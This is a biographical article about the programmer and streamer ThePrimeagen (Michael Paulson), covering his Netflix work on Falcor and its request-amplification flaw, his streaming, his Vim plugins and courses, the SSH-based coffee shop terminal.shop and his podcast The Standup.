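# ThePrimeagen: from Netflix engineer to full-time programming streamer

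## Early jobs and ten years at Netflix

ThePrimeagen is the online name of Michael Paulson, an American programmer who now earns his living from programming streams, videos, courses and a podcast. He started a text-message marketing company around 2010 and joined Netflix in 2013. In August 2015 he co-wrote the company's announcement of Falcor, its library for fetching data. He began streaming in June 2018, and in April 2024 he left Netflix to stream full time.

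Much of this story comes from his March 2025 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, transcribed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for ThePrimeagen*. He was speaking from memory, sometimes about events more than ten years old, and he often said that a name or date was a guess. His word is the only source for his early jobs and most of his work at Netflix, though some outside evidence supports his account of his work on Falcor.

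His audience is mostly programmers. He streams on Twitch, a live video site built around games, where viewers type comments in a chat while they watch. Several programming tools come up throughout his career. Vim is a keyboard-driven text editor, and Neovim is a newer version that is easier to extend, usually with plugins, which add new functions. A terminal is a window for operating a computer by typing commands, and SSH (Secure Shell) is an encrypted way to use another computer from a terminal.

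The AI tools he has used and argued about are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write prose and code on request. GitHub Copilot, first previewed in 2021, suggests code as the programmer types. Given a task, a coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself until it marks the task as done. "Skill issue" is programmers' slang, often joking, for a failure caused by the user's lack of skill rather than by the tool.

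### Montana State and the first jobs

Paulson first programmed as a boy in Graal Online, a Zelda-style game with a level editor and a C-like scripting language. He stared at the symbols until he could make things happen in the game. At Montana State University, in Bozeman, he failed pre-calculus twice and got a C on the third try. He says he then got the highest score in the school on the Calculus I final. He credits repetition, since he would go to class, then to the math learning center, then do the textbook problems again at home.

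He had similar trouble with recursion, in which a function calls itself. Every example in his course looked to him like a complicated way to write an ordinary loop. He finally saw a use for it in a lab assignment to find a path through a maze, where his program had to try each direction from a square, keep track of where it had been and back out of dead ends. He says he learns by going from the concrete to the abstract and is bad at the reverse.

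While still a student, Paulson took contract work writing robot software for the government under a professor, Hunter Lloyd. Lloyd gave him a computer, a robot and an incomplete set of manuals, and asked him to write drivers, the code that lets a program control hardware, for the flash memory, the network port and a motor. The robot gave almost no sign of what its software was doing, so Paulson added lines that printed values as the program ran and reasoned backward from the output, a technique called print debugging. Many programmers prefer a debugger, which pauses a program and lets them inspect it, but at Netflix the faulty code ran on rented Amazon servers that Paulson did not know how to log in to, so he relied on printing there too.

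His startup, Via Text, let businesses send offers to customers by text message. He estimates that 80 percent of phones at the time were simple ones, and he carried a flip phone himself while selling the product. The company failed after one to two and a half years. Text-message marketing later became common, and he thinks he was about five years early, which he calls bad luck rather than vision.

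He needed a salary, so he took a job at Schedulicity, a small appointment-booking company. There he took objects out of the database and displayed them on web pages, and each morning he knew exactly what he would be doing that day. He still calls that the worst condition a programmer can be in. His next employer, WebFilings, expected 60 hours a week, but the work was new to him. He wrote a library that let a web page pinch and zoom like an iPad app, working out the matrix arithmetic by hand, and built his own system for assembling JavaScript programs.

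One of the newer tools he picked up was RxJS, a library for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. It lets a programmer filter and combine streams of events, such as clicks, key presses or server replies, much like items in a list. Netflix used RxJS heavily, and in 2013 a manager there, Jeff Wagner, noticed it in Paulson's background and sent him a personal note inviting him to interview. Halfway through the interviews, Paulson was sure he had the job. He moved to Los Gatos, California, to join the company, whose culture statement he remembers as "hire fast, fire fast".

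### The television team and Groovy

Wagner's team made the Netflix app for televisions. In 2013, a PlayStation 3 was a common way to get Netflix onto a television. Paulson's first assignment was to plug one in, get the app running and report what he had learned a couple of days later, and after that he fixed bugs.

He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he has always looked at himself as "a tools engineer", and he estimates that he spent most of his ten years at Netflix building things for other developers. One example is the code that packages messages on a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between a television and a server. He likes such work because developers usually need what they ask for, while ordinary customers often need something else. He also calls himself a generalist, and the Groovy episode mostly shows his willingness to learn what nobody else wanted to.

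Groovy is a programming language that runs on the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. Netflix used it for the middle layer of its television service, between the data stores and the screen. By Paulson's account, none of the forty-odd engineers around him understood it; they had patched scripts together until the scripts worked. He found this out by accident. Colleagues had told him that the system would run his tasks side by side without trouble, so he tried a command that should have briefly paused the program. Instead, it put the worker thread to sleep and nothing could wake it. He ran the command about ten times, wondering why there was no response, and locked up every machine in staging, the copy of the service that developers use for testing. The developers couldn't work for the rest of the afternoon.

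He then read the Groovy language reference for a day and took on a change to the home screen. Netflix engineers called the structure behind that screen a LoLoMo, or "list of lists of movies", because it is a list of rows that are each a list of films. The same film can appear in two rows for different reasons. *Live Free or Die Hard*, for example, could be in one row because the viewer likes Bruce Willis and in another because they like films about tough men doing tough jobs. Both rows point to the same record for the film, so if the reason for the recommendation is stored on that record, both rows show the same reason, and it is wrong for one of them.

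Paulson fixed the problem by adding a layer. Each place in a row now held a small recommendation object, which contained the reason and pointed to the film. The reason could therefore differ from row to row, while the film's title and description were still stored only once. The new name was LoLoRoMo, with the added syllable standing for "recommendation". The technique is standard in programming, but he says his colleagues were impressed that he had done it in Groovy, and from then on they brought him their Groovy problems.

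### Falcor and the request that could stop a server

Falcor lets an app request exactly the items it needs. It presents everything Netflix stores as one large object in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the app requests a value by giving its path, such as row 0, column 0, title. According to InfoQ's *Getting JSON Data with Netflix Falcor* (2015), the library also keeps data it has already fetched, combines several requests into one and does not repeat a request still under way. Netflix publicly announced Falcor on August 17, 2015, according to Ramel's *Netflix Releases Open Data-Fetching Developer Preview* (2015).

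Krill, in *Netflix builds JavaScript library to fetch data*, names three Netflix engineers behind the Falcor announcement: Jafar Husain, Paul Taylor and Michael Paulson. Paulson says that he and one other person were responsible for making the library work on phones, televisions and the web. Husain appears to have designed it, since the slides for his conference talk *One Model Everywhere* bill him as Falcor's architect. Paulson also recalls that during this period he found a colleague's code for sorting out duplicate requests so odd that he deleted it and started again. He then had to handle one special case after another, and ended up with almost the same code, line for line.

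He also says that he discovered a flaw in Falcor through which one person could have shut down the Netflix interface. It came from the library's main convenience. An app that wants a whole screen of films does not have to write out every path; it can ask for rows 0 to 10, columns 0 to 10, titles and descriptions. Ranges include both ends, so that is 11 rows and 11 columns:

11 × 11 × 2 = 242 values

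Now put 10,000 in place of each 10. The request grows by six characters.

10,001 × 10,001 × 2 = 200,040,002 values

Paulson's own example has a third range, also up to 10,000, which would bring the total to about a trillion for each property requested.

No Netflix home screen has 10,000 rows, so nearly all of these paths are empty. If an app requests ten videos from a list of three and the server returns only those three, the app can't distinguish the empty places from ones it hasn't requested yet, so it will request them again. To prevent this, Falcor's server had a setting called "materialize" that put a marker at every empty path. With that setting on, the size of the response depended on the size of the request, however little data existed. At 16 bytes each, a typical minimum for a Java object, 200 million empty markers would take up 3.2 gigabytes. If the server didn't crash, it would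 still have to convert them all to text to send them.

Netflix's *The Falcor Router*, the documentation for the public version of the server software, supports Paulson's description of the format. One request can carry many paths and ranges, and the sample code inserts an explicit empty value where an item does not exist. But this was a separate version for Node, a system for running JavaScript on servers, and Krill reported that it was not yet in production use, so the documentation cannot confirm that Netflix's own servers would have crashed.

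If he is right, an attacker could have stopped people from browsing Netflix with a single computer. Most denial-of-service attacks need many computers sending junk traffic, which is why they are called "distributed" (DDoS). Here, each request would have stopped one machine, so 50 requests would have stopped 50 machines, and a simple loop could have kept them down. Films already playing would have continued, but nobody could have browsed to a new one.

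Engineers usually deal with a dangerous fault by rolling back to the previous version of the software while they repair the new one. This fault had been in production for years, so recent versions had it too. Paulson says rolling back would have meant returning to 2011 and losing everything built since. The engineers had to write a fix for the running system instead. He says he reported the flaw to the security team and wrote the first fix.

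On the Lex Fridman Podcast he added that the bug was bad enough to get its own name, "Repulsive Grizzly Attack", and that he was a little upset to find himself missing from the article about it. Material that Netflix released in July 2017 supports some of this. *How Netflix DDoS'd Itself to Help Protect the Entire Internet* (Newman, 2017), published in *Wired*, describes a June 2016 test in which the Netflix security engineer Scott Behrens brought the site down in front of dozens of coworkers with a small number of carefully chosen requests. Netflix had moved its customers to other servers for the exercise. Repulsive Grizzly is the name of a testing tool that Netflix released as open source on the day Behrens presented the work at the DEF CON security conference. In *Starting the Avalanche*, Behrens promised such tools to anyone who wanted to test their own systems for the same weakness.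 Paulson seems to have applied the tool's name to the bug.

The mechanism also differs somewhat. Behrens told Newman that one request at the front might set off 10,000 requests inside the network, spreading the load through the services behind the gateway. In Paulson's version, the machine that receives the request fills its own memory. In both attacks, a request that is easy to send takes far more computing resources to answer. A huge Falcor request could well have caused either kind of damage, but Newman does not mention Falcor. She credits Behrens, his colleague Jeremy Heffner "and others" without naming Paulson, so Paulson's complaint is accurate on that point. Only his own account supports his claim that he found the flaw first, though he was well placed to find it as one of the people who built and announced Falcor.

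### Twenty engineers for *Black Mirror*

A much simpler change involved far more people. In the first episode of the British anthology series *Black Mirror*, a kidnapper blackmails the prime minister into having sex with a pig. Netflix had taken over the series and was about to release its own first season, the third overall. Paulson remembers being called into a room with vice presidents and a product designer, who asked him to reverse the order of the seasons so that new viewers wouldn't see that episode first.

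On the screen, this means reversing a short list. But the data sent to the screen didn't indicate which shows to reverse, and adding that information required work from teams across the company. The team that ran the internal catalog, where staff record facts about each title, had to add a way to mark a show as reversed and store the mark. Another team, which passed catalog data on to the rest of Netflix, had to include the mark. Paulson wrote the code that brought it down to the apps. The website, mobile and television teams then each had to change their own screens, as did the team behind the billboard, the large promotion at the top of the home page.

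He also asked for more than the vice presidents had. He argued that other shows would need similar treatment, so the catalog should let staff reverse the order of episodes as well as seasons, and hide the numbers altogether. For example, viewers of Chelsea Handler's talk show wanted the latest episode and didn't need its number. Several topical series did later need the reversal.

Because the senior people had put him in charge, he could ask each team's manager for one engineer and explain that the *Black Mirror* release was a couple of months away. The managers agreed. He directed about 20 engineers, none of whom reported to him, and they finished in what he calls "about three weeks worth of effort". He thought that was quick for a large company, and he credits Netflix for letting an engineer go from team to team without a chain of meetings. He also concludes that no feature is small at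 such a company.

### Breakages and the C++ years

Paulson admits to breaking the live service several times. In PHP, the language of his startup, a variable marked "static" lasts only as long as the server takes to answer one request. He assumed the same was true at Netflix, but such variables outlived the request there, so data from one customer's visit leaked into the next. Customers began to appear in the wrong countries. Another time, the home page was counting down to the release of a Lady Gaga video, and the display froze at zero. Reloading the page fixed it, but Wagner and people in Hollywood were upset.

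In early 2023, when he already had a following on Twitch and YouTube, he told Wagner and Carpenter (2023), in *Balancing Legacy Code, Content Creation, and Career Growth with The Primeagen*, that he was working on Netflix's television product again, now in C++. The code base was older than his decade at the company and held about 500,000 commits, or recorded changes. A website can be repaired in minutes, but Netflix could not ask television makers to send new C++ to sets already in people's homes. The team therefore made fixed releases a few times a year and added only critical repairs to old ones. This made him strict about his own commits. He submitted each piece of work as a single, clearly labeled change on top of everything already tested, so that someone could find and remove it if it turned out to be faulty.

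## Streaming, Vim and teaching alongside the job

Paulson started streaming because of a charity drive at Netflix for Extra Life, a fundraiser in which people play games live to collect donations for sick children. He could choose the hospital that received the money he raised. His friend Guy Cirino, an engineer, was taking part with a group and told him to join. Paulson wanted to learn how to stream first, so around June 2018 he began practicing on Twitch by playing Fortnite. He also wanted to become a Twitch affiliate, which would let him take paid subscriptions and give that money to the charity too.

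He enjoyed it and kept streaming after the event, and one day he decided to program instead of play. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he loved Vim, thought he was fast at it and guessed that people might like to watch, although Twitch had no real programming section at the time. About 30 people turned up, which felt to him like an incredible number.

For years after that, he worked at Netflix during the day and streamed three nights a week until about two in the morning, sometimes programming and sometimes playing games. He also began making YouTube videos. An editor who goes by Flip offered to work on them full time, and the two agreed to split the YouTube income evenly, though for years there was almost none.

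He took his online name from the final boss of *Turok 2*, a Nintendo 64 game released in 1998. He was in fifth grade, played it ten hours a day for a month until he beat it, and thought the name would be cool. He used it in online games, then dropped it as an adult and went by Michael Paulson. Around 2017 or 2018 he changed his Twitter handle back because he was annoyed with other programmers. He thought they had become pretentious, competing to build the most sophisticated system and treating everyone else as too dumb to understand it. He says his goal when he started streaming programming was to "destroy whatever that tech mentality was". He wanted beginners to ask dumb questions and build odd things, even things that already existed, to learn how those things work.

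### The streams and their audience

Paulson's favorite project, from 2024, was a program that let his Twitch chat play the shooting game *Doom*. It used a version of the game, made by someone else, that draws its picture in letters and symbols so that it can run in a terminal. Viewers typed letters such as W to walk forward, and if most of the people typing within a short period chose W, the program held that key down for 150 milliseconds.

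But Twitch video reaches viewers about five seconds late, so they would have been steering by an old picture. Paulson sent the picture to a separate website instead, which cut the delay to about 70 milliseconds. He now had to send a constantly changing, colored screen of text to more than a thousand people at once, so he wrote his own compression. It used techniques such as run-length encoding, which replaces a string of identical symbols with one symbol and a count. By his account, this reduced gigabytes of data to kilobytes. Chat messages still arrived slightly late, and the crowd kept turning too far and missing doors, but the crowd finished the first level.

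He has two YouTube channels. In his course notes, *Git*, he labels ThePrimeagen "Hand Crafted", meaning edited videos, and ThePrimeTimeagen "Engineering News", where he reacts to articles and other people's videos. *AI is overrated*, freeCodeCamp's notes to an interview with him, describes his YouTube videos as derived from his live Twitch streams.

In March 2025 he estimated his live audience at 1,500 to 3,000 people on Twitch, 800 to 2,000 on YouTube and about 50 on X. He considers Twitch's chat the best because the same jokes spread from channel to channel and everyone knows them. YouTube viewers more often come to learn. They can also rewind a live stream, so a comment may respond to something he said 20 minutes earlier.

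Follower counts are much larger. On October 6, 2026, the tracking site CreatorDB's *@theprimeagen* page showed 550,000 subscribers for his YouTube channel of edited videos, 276,855 followers on Instagram and 78,700 on TikTok. The total of about 906,000 double-counts people who follow him on more than one platform and leaves out Twitch and his second YouTube channel. The edited channel had gained only about 3,000 subscribers in a year, and its last upload was two months old.

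### What he advocates in Vim

Paulson says he was once probably the biggest hater of Vim. He now recommends its commands, known as Vim motions, more than the program itself, and other editors can use them through plugins. In Vim's insert mode, pressing a letter adds it to the text, as in any editor. In normal mode, the letters are commands. The Escape key switches from insert mode back to normal mode.

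Suppose a program contains this line, and the programmer wants it to connect to `production` instead:

`connect("staging-server-2")`

With a mouse, the programmer takes one hand off the keyboard, drags from just after the first quotation mark to just before the second, and moves the hand back to type the new name. Double-clicking is faster, but in many editors it would select only part of a hyphenated name. In Vim, with the cursor at the start of the line, the programmer presses `ci"`, types `production` and presses Escape. The `c` stands for "change", the `i` stands for "inside", and the last character specifies the delimiter, here a quotation mark. Vim finds the quotation marks, deletes the text between them, however long it is, and switches to insert mode.

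The parts of the command also work in other combinations. Replacing `c` with `d` deletes the text without switching modes, and `y` copies it. Replacing the quotation mark with a parenthesis, square bracket or curly brace applies the action to the text inside those instead. Learning these three actions and four enclosures gives a user 12 commands. Another of Paulson's examples is `dap`, which deletes the whole block of code around the cursor.

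He uses `ci"` constantly when he needs several similar lines. He copies a line, pastes it below and uses the command to change the text in quotation marks. He concedes that copying and pasting probably take as long in Vim as elsewhere, but says Vim saves time in getting to the text and clearing it. He also warns that the benefits take a long time to arrive, and that Vim is far worse than an ordinary editor for anyone unwilling to put up with the learning.

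He sets up the rest of his computer on the same principle, an approach he credits to the strategy game *StarCraft*. He works on one monitor, with the text so large that only about 25 lines of code fit, and switches to each window with its own key combination: Alt-1 for the browser, Alt-2 for Twitch chat, Alt-3 for his code. He thinks that hunting for a window by eye wastes attention. Fridman, who uses three monitors, objected that people are good at jumping around a page with their eyes and can take in its structure faster that way than with any series of key presses. Paulson agreed that this might be true for an article with a large graph, but said that he can only focus on about a square inch at a time.

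In his biography at Frontend Masters, a subscription site for programming courses, he praises Vim for allowing "an infinite amount of tweaking". But he writes down whatever annoys him and changes his settings only about once a year, because the search for a perfect editor would never end. The latest round had taken him about 100 hours.

### Harpoon

Harpoon is Paulson's plugin for moving between files in Neovim. A large program may have thousands of files, but he finds that work on one feature usually involves about three. Most editors have a command for returning to the previous file, which works well for two files but not three. Programmers can also use a fuzzy finder, which lists files whose names roughly match a few typed letters, but they have to search again each time they switch files. In his introduction to *Harpoon*, Paulson says he is tired of both.

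When he starts work, he uses Harpoon to mark up to four files and give each its own key. He opens them with Control and H, T, N or S, the same four keys in every project. He says he arrived at this system after spending three months working out the best way to move between files. Vim can already bookmark files with a feature called marks, which he teaches in *VIM Fundamentals* (2021), his course on the editor. Harpoon makes this quicker, in keeping with the aim of "the fewest keystrokes" in the motto on the original *Harpoon* page. He was already showing Harpoon to students in that course as part of an ideal setup.

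Other programmers adopted the plugin, although he says he built it just for himself. A directory entry for *ThePrimeagen/harpoon* showed 9,168 stars in July 2026. Stars are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they measure interest rather than use. Paulson does not enjoy the attention that comes with a popular plugin. He finished a second version but left the first as the default to avoid thousands of questions from people whose setup would have changed. He says that maintaining Falcor in public crushed his soul and left him "allergic" to such work.

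### Does editing speed matter?

Many programmers object that they spend most of their time thinking, so faster editing would hardly help. A rough estimate supports them, since someone who used `ci"` 200 times a day and saved two seconds each time would save less than seven minutes daily.

Paulson replied to this on the Lex Fridman Podcast: "Most of the time I'm not thinking, I'm programming." He argued that once people know their language and problem well, they know what they want to write, and getting it onto the screen becomes one of the bottlenecks. He said he has often been held up purely because he couldn't type fast enough. He was describing his own experience and offered no measurements, and his argument applies best to experts doing familiar work. In his job at Schedulicity, however, he had hated knowing exactly what to write.

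His better argument is that programmers briefly stop thinking about the problem when they have to look down for a key or remember how to do something in the editor. A programmer who types and edits automatically can keep thinking about the problem, which could matter even if the commands saved no time.

He also sees learning an editor as a matter of craft. A programmer may spend 50,000 hours in an editor over a lifetime, and he thinks that never learning it properly "says a lot about your character as a programmer". That is a harsh judgment from someone who wants programming to be less pretentious, although he adds that he doesn't mind which editor people use as long as they know it well.

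### The courses

Paulson's longest-running teaching work is for Frontend Masters, which became Master.dev in 2026. Its chief executive, Marc Grabanski, wrote in *Today, Frontend Masters becomes Master.dev* that many of its most-watched courses had nothing to do with the front end, the part of a website that users see. Paulson's courses fit that description. *VIM Fundamentals*, which runs 4 hours 14 minutes according to Frontend Masters' *Vim Courses*, goes from opening and closing the editor to writing a small plugin.

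In *Developer Productivity* (2021) he taught students to set up a new computer automatically with Ansible, a tool made for configuring many machines. He returned to the subject in *My Dev Setup Is Better Than Yours* (2025), building part of the setup in Ansible and then doing the same job with short scripts in Bash, a command language that most Linux systems already have. In one lesson he defends reinventing the wheel, arguing that people who build a tool understand it and can adapt it to their needs.

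Several of his courses, such as *Rust for TypeScript Developers* (2023), teach programming languages to people who already know one. In January 2024 he added a course on HTMX and Go, tools for building websites with less JavaScript. In *Polyglot Programming*, which Frontend Masters lists at 8 hours 49 minutes, he builds and tests the same small command-line program in TypeScript, then Go, then Rust, so students can compare the languages on a problem they have already solved. He also teaches job-interview problems in *The Last Algorithms Course You'll Need* (2022) and version control in *Everything You'll Need to Know About Git* (2024).

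| Course | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *VIM Fundamentals* | April 20, 2021 | 4 h 14 min |
| *Developer Productivity* | October 19, 2021 | 4 h 17 min |
| *The Last Algorithms Course You'll Need* | September 12, 2022 | 9 h 20 min |
| *Rust for TypeScript Developers* | April 25, 2023 | 5 h 19 min |
| *Everything You'll Need to Know About Git* | May 6, 2024 | 3 h 23 min |
| *My Dev Setup Is Better Than Yours* | January 31, 2025 | 3 h 28 min |

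The first four came out while he was still at Netflix. In the algorithms course, he usually explains an idea first, often on a whiteboard, then writes the code live and tests it with a practice program he calls the "kata machine", after the drills that martial arts students repeat. For quicksort, a method of sorting a list, he explains how to pick one item, move smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then do the same to each side. He then writes the two functions that do this.

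The Git course shows his preference for starting with something concrete. Git records a project's history as a series of commits, and most people learn it by memorizing a list of commands. Paulson has students make a commit and then find it on their own disk, in the hidden folder where Git keeps its data. They use a command to print its contents. The commit points to a "tree", which represents a folder, and the tree points to "blobs", which hold the contents of files. Students can see that Git stores whole files and not just the changes.

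Later he has them create a branch, which is a separate line of work, add a commit to it, delete the branch and get it back. They can recover it because a branch is only a name that points to a commit, and deleting the name leaves the commit on the disk, at least for a while. Students find the lost commit in the reflog, Git's log of where the user has been, and give it a new name.

He also teaches bisecting, a way to find the commit that introduced a bug. Git picks a commit halfway through the history and the programmer checks whether the bug is there, which rules out half of the remaining commits. Nineteen checks would be enough to search 500,000 commits in a row, about as many as Netflix's television code had. He recommends combining related changes into one commit before sharing them, as he did at Netflix.

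Paulson also teaches through Boot.dev, a site where students learn by writing code. Boot.dev's *ThePrimeagen* page lists *Learn Git*, *Learn Git 2* and *Learn the HTTP Protocol*, the last about the rules that browsers and servers use to communicate. The first Git course has 11 chapters and, like his Frontend Masters course, explains how Git stores its data before introducing branches. In a video described in *Learn Git The Full Course*, he works through both Git courses and comments as he goes. In October 2026, Boot.dev's *Learn Git* page listed 67,635 students. Anyone can start the course for free, so many may not have finished.

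## Leaving Netflix and the ventures that followed

Paulson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2025 that he had gone full time in April 2024. The month comes only from his own account, but other evidence is consistent with it. The notes to a Frontend Masters podcast episode of January 24, 2024 still call him a Netflix engineer, and undated notes by freeCodeCamp describe him as having "recently left his job at Netflix to stream full-time".

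### Why he left, and what he misses

Another streamer prompted Paulson to leave Netflix. On February 17, 2024, the Streamer Awards, an annual ceremony for live broadcasters, gave its first prize for software and game development. Paulson announced the category, and PirateSoftware, a game developer who streams his work, won it. Around that time PirateSoftware gave Paulson a challenge coin, a medallion of the kind that military units give their members, and told him to stream full time. Paulson left about two months after the awards, though he tells the story as if the two events came together. He calls the time in between emotional turmoil and "pretty awful".

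The decision was hard because he liked his job. Netflix was safe, the work was fun and difficult, and he thought highly of his boss, whom he still texts. An audience could love him one day and hate him the next. That hardly mattered while he had a salary, because he could drop the channel if the public turned on him, but once the channel was his living, he would have to put up with it.

He says his age was the deciding factor. When he joined Netflix, he had told himself that people get fewer chances to do something unusual as they get older. He had the same thought in 2024, when he felt that streaming full time might be "the last crazy thing I get to do".

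A year later, the audience had not turned against him, and he told Fridman that people attacked him surprisingly rarely. He talked much more about missing his colleagues. He still had Flip, his video editor, but no team, product schedule or manager, and he called the work very lonely. He missed seeing how other engineers solved problems. Even when he hated a solution, he would think it over and learn a new technique. He thinks this kind of learning gets scarcer with experience. A beginner can learn from almost anyone who has programmed for a couple of years, but a veteran can learn from far fewer people. At Netflix, he had been forced to work through hard problems with some of them.

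According to freeCodeCamp, ThePrimeagen was streaming about a dozen hours a week. His two best-known ventures since then have both been group efforts.

### A coffee shop without a web page

One of the ventures, the coffee company terminal.shop, was under way before Paulson left Netflix. By his estimate, he and TJ DeVries began talking about it around the autumn of 2023. DeVries, a programmer and streamer known as Teej, is a close friend and fellow Neovim enthusiast. The two had noticed that everyone with an online following seemed to be selling something, while Paulson had nothing to sell. He didn't enjoy making merchandise such as T-shirts, and he disliked how some people promoted one product after another.

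He was especially wary of selling software. A viewer might build a startup on a programming tool he recommended, or change careers because of it, and his advice could turn out to be bad. The worst outcome of buying coffee is a disappointing cup, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he could not imagine feeling bad about people buying it.

The two men first joked about a product that people could order only from inside Neovim. Then they thought of coffee, which they assumed every developer loves, and replaced Neovim with SSH because far more programmers have it. Even someone who uses VS Code, Microsoft's editor, can order from its built-in terminal.

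Four other people joined them. Dax Raad works on SST, a tool for building and running software on cloud servers, and Adam Elmore is a programmer known online as adamdotdev. David Hill, who also works for the web software company Laravel, did the design. Paulson refers to the fourth only as Liz and says the company could not have managed without her. He also says the group set up the whole supply chain itself.

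Paulson and DeVries wrote much of the shop's program live on stream for thousands of viewers. The coffee went on sale in spring 2024 at React Miami, a conference for users of React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. *A coffee shop for your terminal* (Bashbunni, 2024) reports that the coffee sold out within days and that posts about it got about five million impressions on Twitter. Impressions count each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for many. Bashbunni works for Charm, whose free tools the shop uses, and the post is partly an advertisement for them. She doesn't say how many bags were sold, so the first stock may have been small.

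### How an order works

A customer opens a terminal and types:

`ssh terminal.shop`

This opens an encrypted connection to the shop's server. On a first visit, the customer's computer normally shows a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the server's key, and prompts the customer to confirm the connection. If the customer agrees, the computer stores the key and displays a warning if the server's key later changes.

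An SSH connection usually gives the visitor a command line on the other machine, where they can run programs. The shop prevents this with Wish, the first of three Charm tools. Wish is a library for building SSH servers that run one particular program for each visitor, so someone who connects to terminal.shop gets the shop instead of a command line. Bashbunni adds that Wish spared the team from managing SSL certificates, the files a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. However, customers have to decide whether to trust the server's key on their first visit, whereas on the web the browser checks the certificate automatically.

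The second tool, Bubble Tea, runs the menus. A program written with it stores its current state, such as which coffee is highlighted and what is in the cart. When the customer presses the down arrow, one function takes the old state and the key press and returns a new state with the next coffee highlighted. Another function turns the new state into text, which the server sends to the customer's screen. The same thing happens when the customer resizes the window. This design was new to the team, and they told Charm that getting used to it had been the hardest part of working with the tools.

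Lip Gloss handles colors, borders, spacing and alignment. The team had drawn the shop in Figma, a design program, and Bashbunni says the finished screens looked just like the drawings.

*Shopping via Terminal* (2024), a customer's blog post, describes a visit that July. The customer resized the window to test the program, and the layout adjusted properly. He didn't mind the lack of pictures, since he knew what coffee beans looked like. The coffee listed on his screen cost $22 and was named "object Object". JavaScript produces that text when a programmer tries to display a whole object as text, and the screenshot's description calls it a rendering bug. It may well have been a joke, though, because the shop names its coffee after terms programmers use. Its dark roast is called "dark mode", after the setting that gives a program a black background.

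Customers pay by typing their card details into the terminal. Everything typed in an SSH session goes to the server at the other end, so the card number has to pass through the shop's own server before it reaches Stripe, an online payment processor. Many web shops avoid this by having the browser send the number straight to the payment company. In March 2025 Paulson said the team was going to add another option, a QR code shown in the terminal that would let customers finish the purchase on a phone.

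### A risk for customers who use SSH at work

The encryption protects an order from eavesdroppers but doesn't protect the customer from the server. This matters little to most visitors, though it can matter a great deal to programmers who have turned on a feature called agent forwarding.

Programmers often log in to other computers with a private key, a secret file that proves who they are. A program called an SSH agent holds the key in memory so that they don't have to unlock it each time. Agent forwarding lets a remote machine use that agent too. For example, if a programmer connects to an office server and from there to GitHub, the server can pass GitHub's request for proof back to the agent on the programmer's own computer, which answers it.

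If the same programmer has turned on forwarding for every connection, terminal.shop's server can make such requests too. The people who run the server, or an intruder who controlled it, could log in to GitHub or an employer's servers as that programmer. They could not copy the key and could use it only while the connection lasted, but a few seconds might be enough to do damage.

SSH leaves agent forwarding off by default, so only people who have changed their settings face this risk. They can switch it off for a single visit by adding a lowercase `-a`:

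`ssh -a terminal.shop`

A more lasting remedy is for customers to allow forwarding only for named servers they trust. This precaution applies to any unfamiliar SSH server, and nothing suggests that the coffee shop has ever misused a customer's keys.

### From joke to subscription

The founders had planned to add an ordinary web page for orders. Raad said the terminal version did so well that they left the web page out and then began work on an API, which lets other programs place orders. In March 2025 the website still showed only the SSH command. Paulson said that anyone who couldn't use SSH should probably not worry about buying the coffee, though he agreed with Fridman that they could learn.

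He told Fridman that he no longer liked any coffee but the shop's and had just ordered 16 bags to win over his family. The shop already offered subscriptions, and by June 2025 it was advertising a monthly box called Cron, named after a program that runs tasks on a schedule. The advertisement appears in the Podbean notes for an episode of *How About Tomorrow?*, the podcast that Raad and Elmore host. The same episode covered their launch of opencode, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, so by then two of the shop's founders had a second, much larger project.

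### The Standup

Paulson and DeVries also work together on a podcast, *The Standup*, named after the short daily meeting where members of a software team tell each other what they are working on. A developer who goes by Trash often joins them. Regular guests include Casey Muratori, a game programmer who lectures on making software run faster, and Carson Gross, the creator of HTMX, which Paulson teaches in one of his courses.

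The show began in 2025. Play Podcasts counted 61 episodes by mid-June 2026, including 24 released that year. If the other 37 came out weekly, the show started around April 2025, a year after Paulson left Netflix. Half of the episodes run longer than 61 minutes. Podstatus' *The Standup* (2026) counted 77 episodes by October 9, 2026, so the hosts had released almost exactly one a week through the summer. Podstatus also listed the podcast at number 129 among technology shows in Apple's United States chart.

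Most episodes are loose, joke-filled group conversations, but the format varies. In a January 2026 episode listed by Audible, Muratori used a whiteboard to explain an outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company whose servers run a large share of the internet. The same month, the hosts interviewed Jonathan Blow, who made the puzzle game *Braid*, about his career and his new game. In another episode, described on radio.dk's *The Standup with ThePrimeagen* page, independent game developers Nolan and Adam discuss where ideas come from, why making many small projects can lead to a big success, and 1 Million Checkboxes, a website where all visitors tick and untick the same million boxes.

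Many of the show's episodes are about AI, but the November 20, 2025 episode is a good example of those that aren't. The hosts made a tier list, a ranking format popular among video game fans, of what they call the "thought-terminating clichés" of software engineering. According to radio.se's *The Standup with ThePrimeagen*, they judged each phrase by how much it helps or hinders people trying to solve a real problem.

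One phrase was "It depends", which is true of most engineering questions but useless unless the speaker says what the answer depends on. Another was "Premature optimization is the root of all evil", a warning against making a program faster before anyone knows which parts are slow. Computer scientist Donald Knuth made the line famous in 1974, but in the same passage he told programmers not to neglect the critical 3 percent of their code where speed matters. People usually quote only the warning, which can end a discussion about a program that really is too slow.

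Paulson and DeVries have also hosted a more conventional interview podcast, *The Top Shelf*. Its Metacast description includes a promise of the best technical speakers they can find and a joke that the format suits Paulson because he can't read.

### How the business earns money

Instead of a salary, Paulson now earns money from Twitch subscriptions, YouTube advertising, courses, coffee and sponsors, and he shares much of it. YouTube normally pays creators 55 percent of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos. If he still splits his share evenly with Flip, he gets $275 of every $1,000 in advertising revenue from his videos. The people behind the shop divide what is left from a $22 bag of coffee after paying for the beans, roasting and packaging.

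Having several sources of income doesn't fully protect him from the risk he weighed in 2024. If his audience turned on him, he would lose subscribers and advertising revenue, sponsors would have less reason to pay him, and fewer people would hear about the coffee. The courses protect him best because they stay on sale after he has recorded them, and other companies bring in many of the students.

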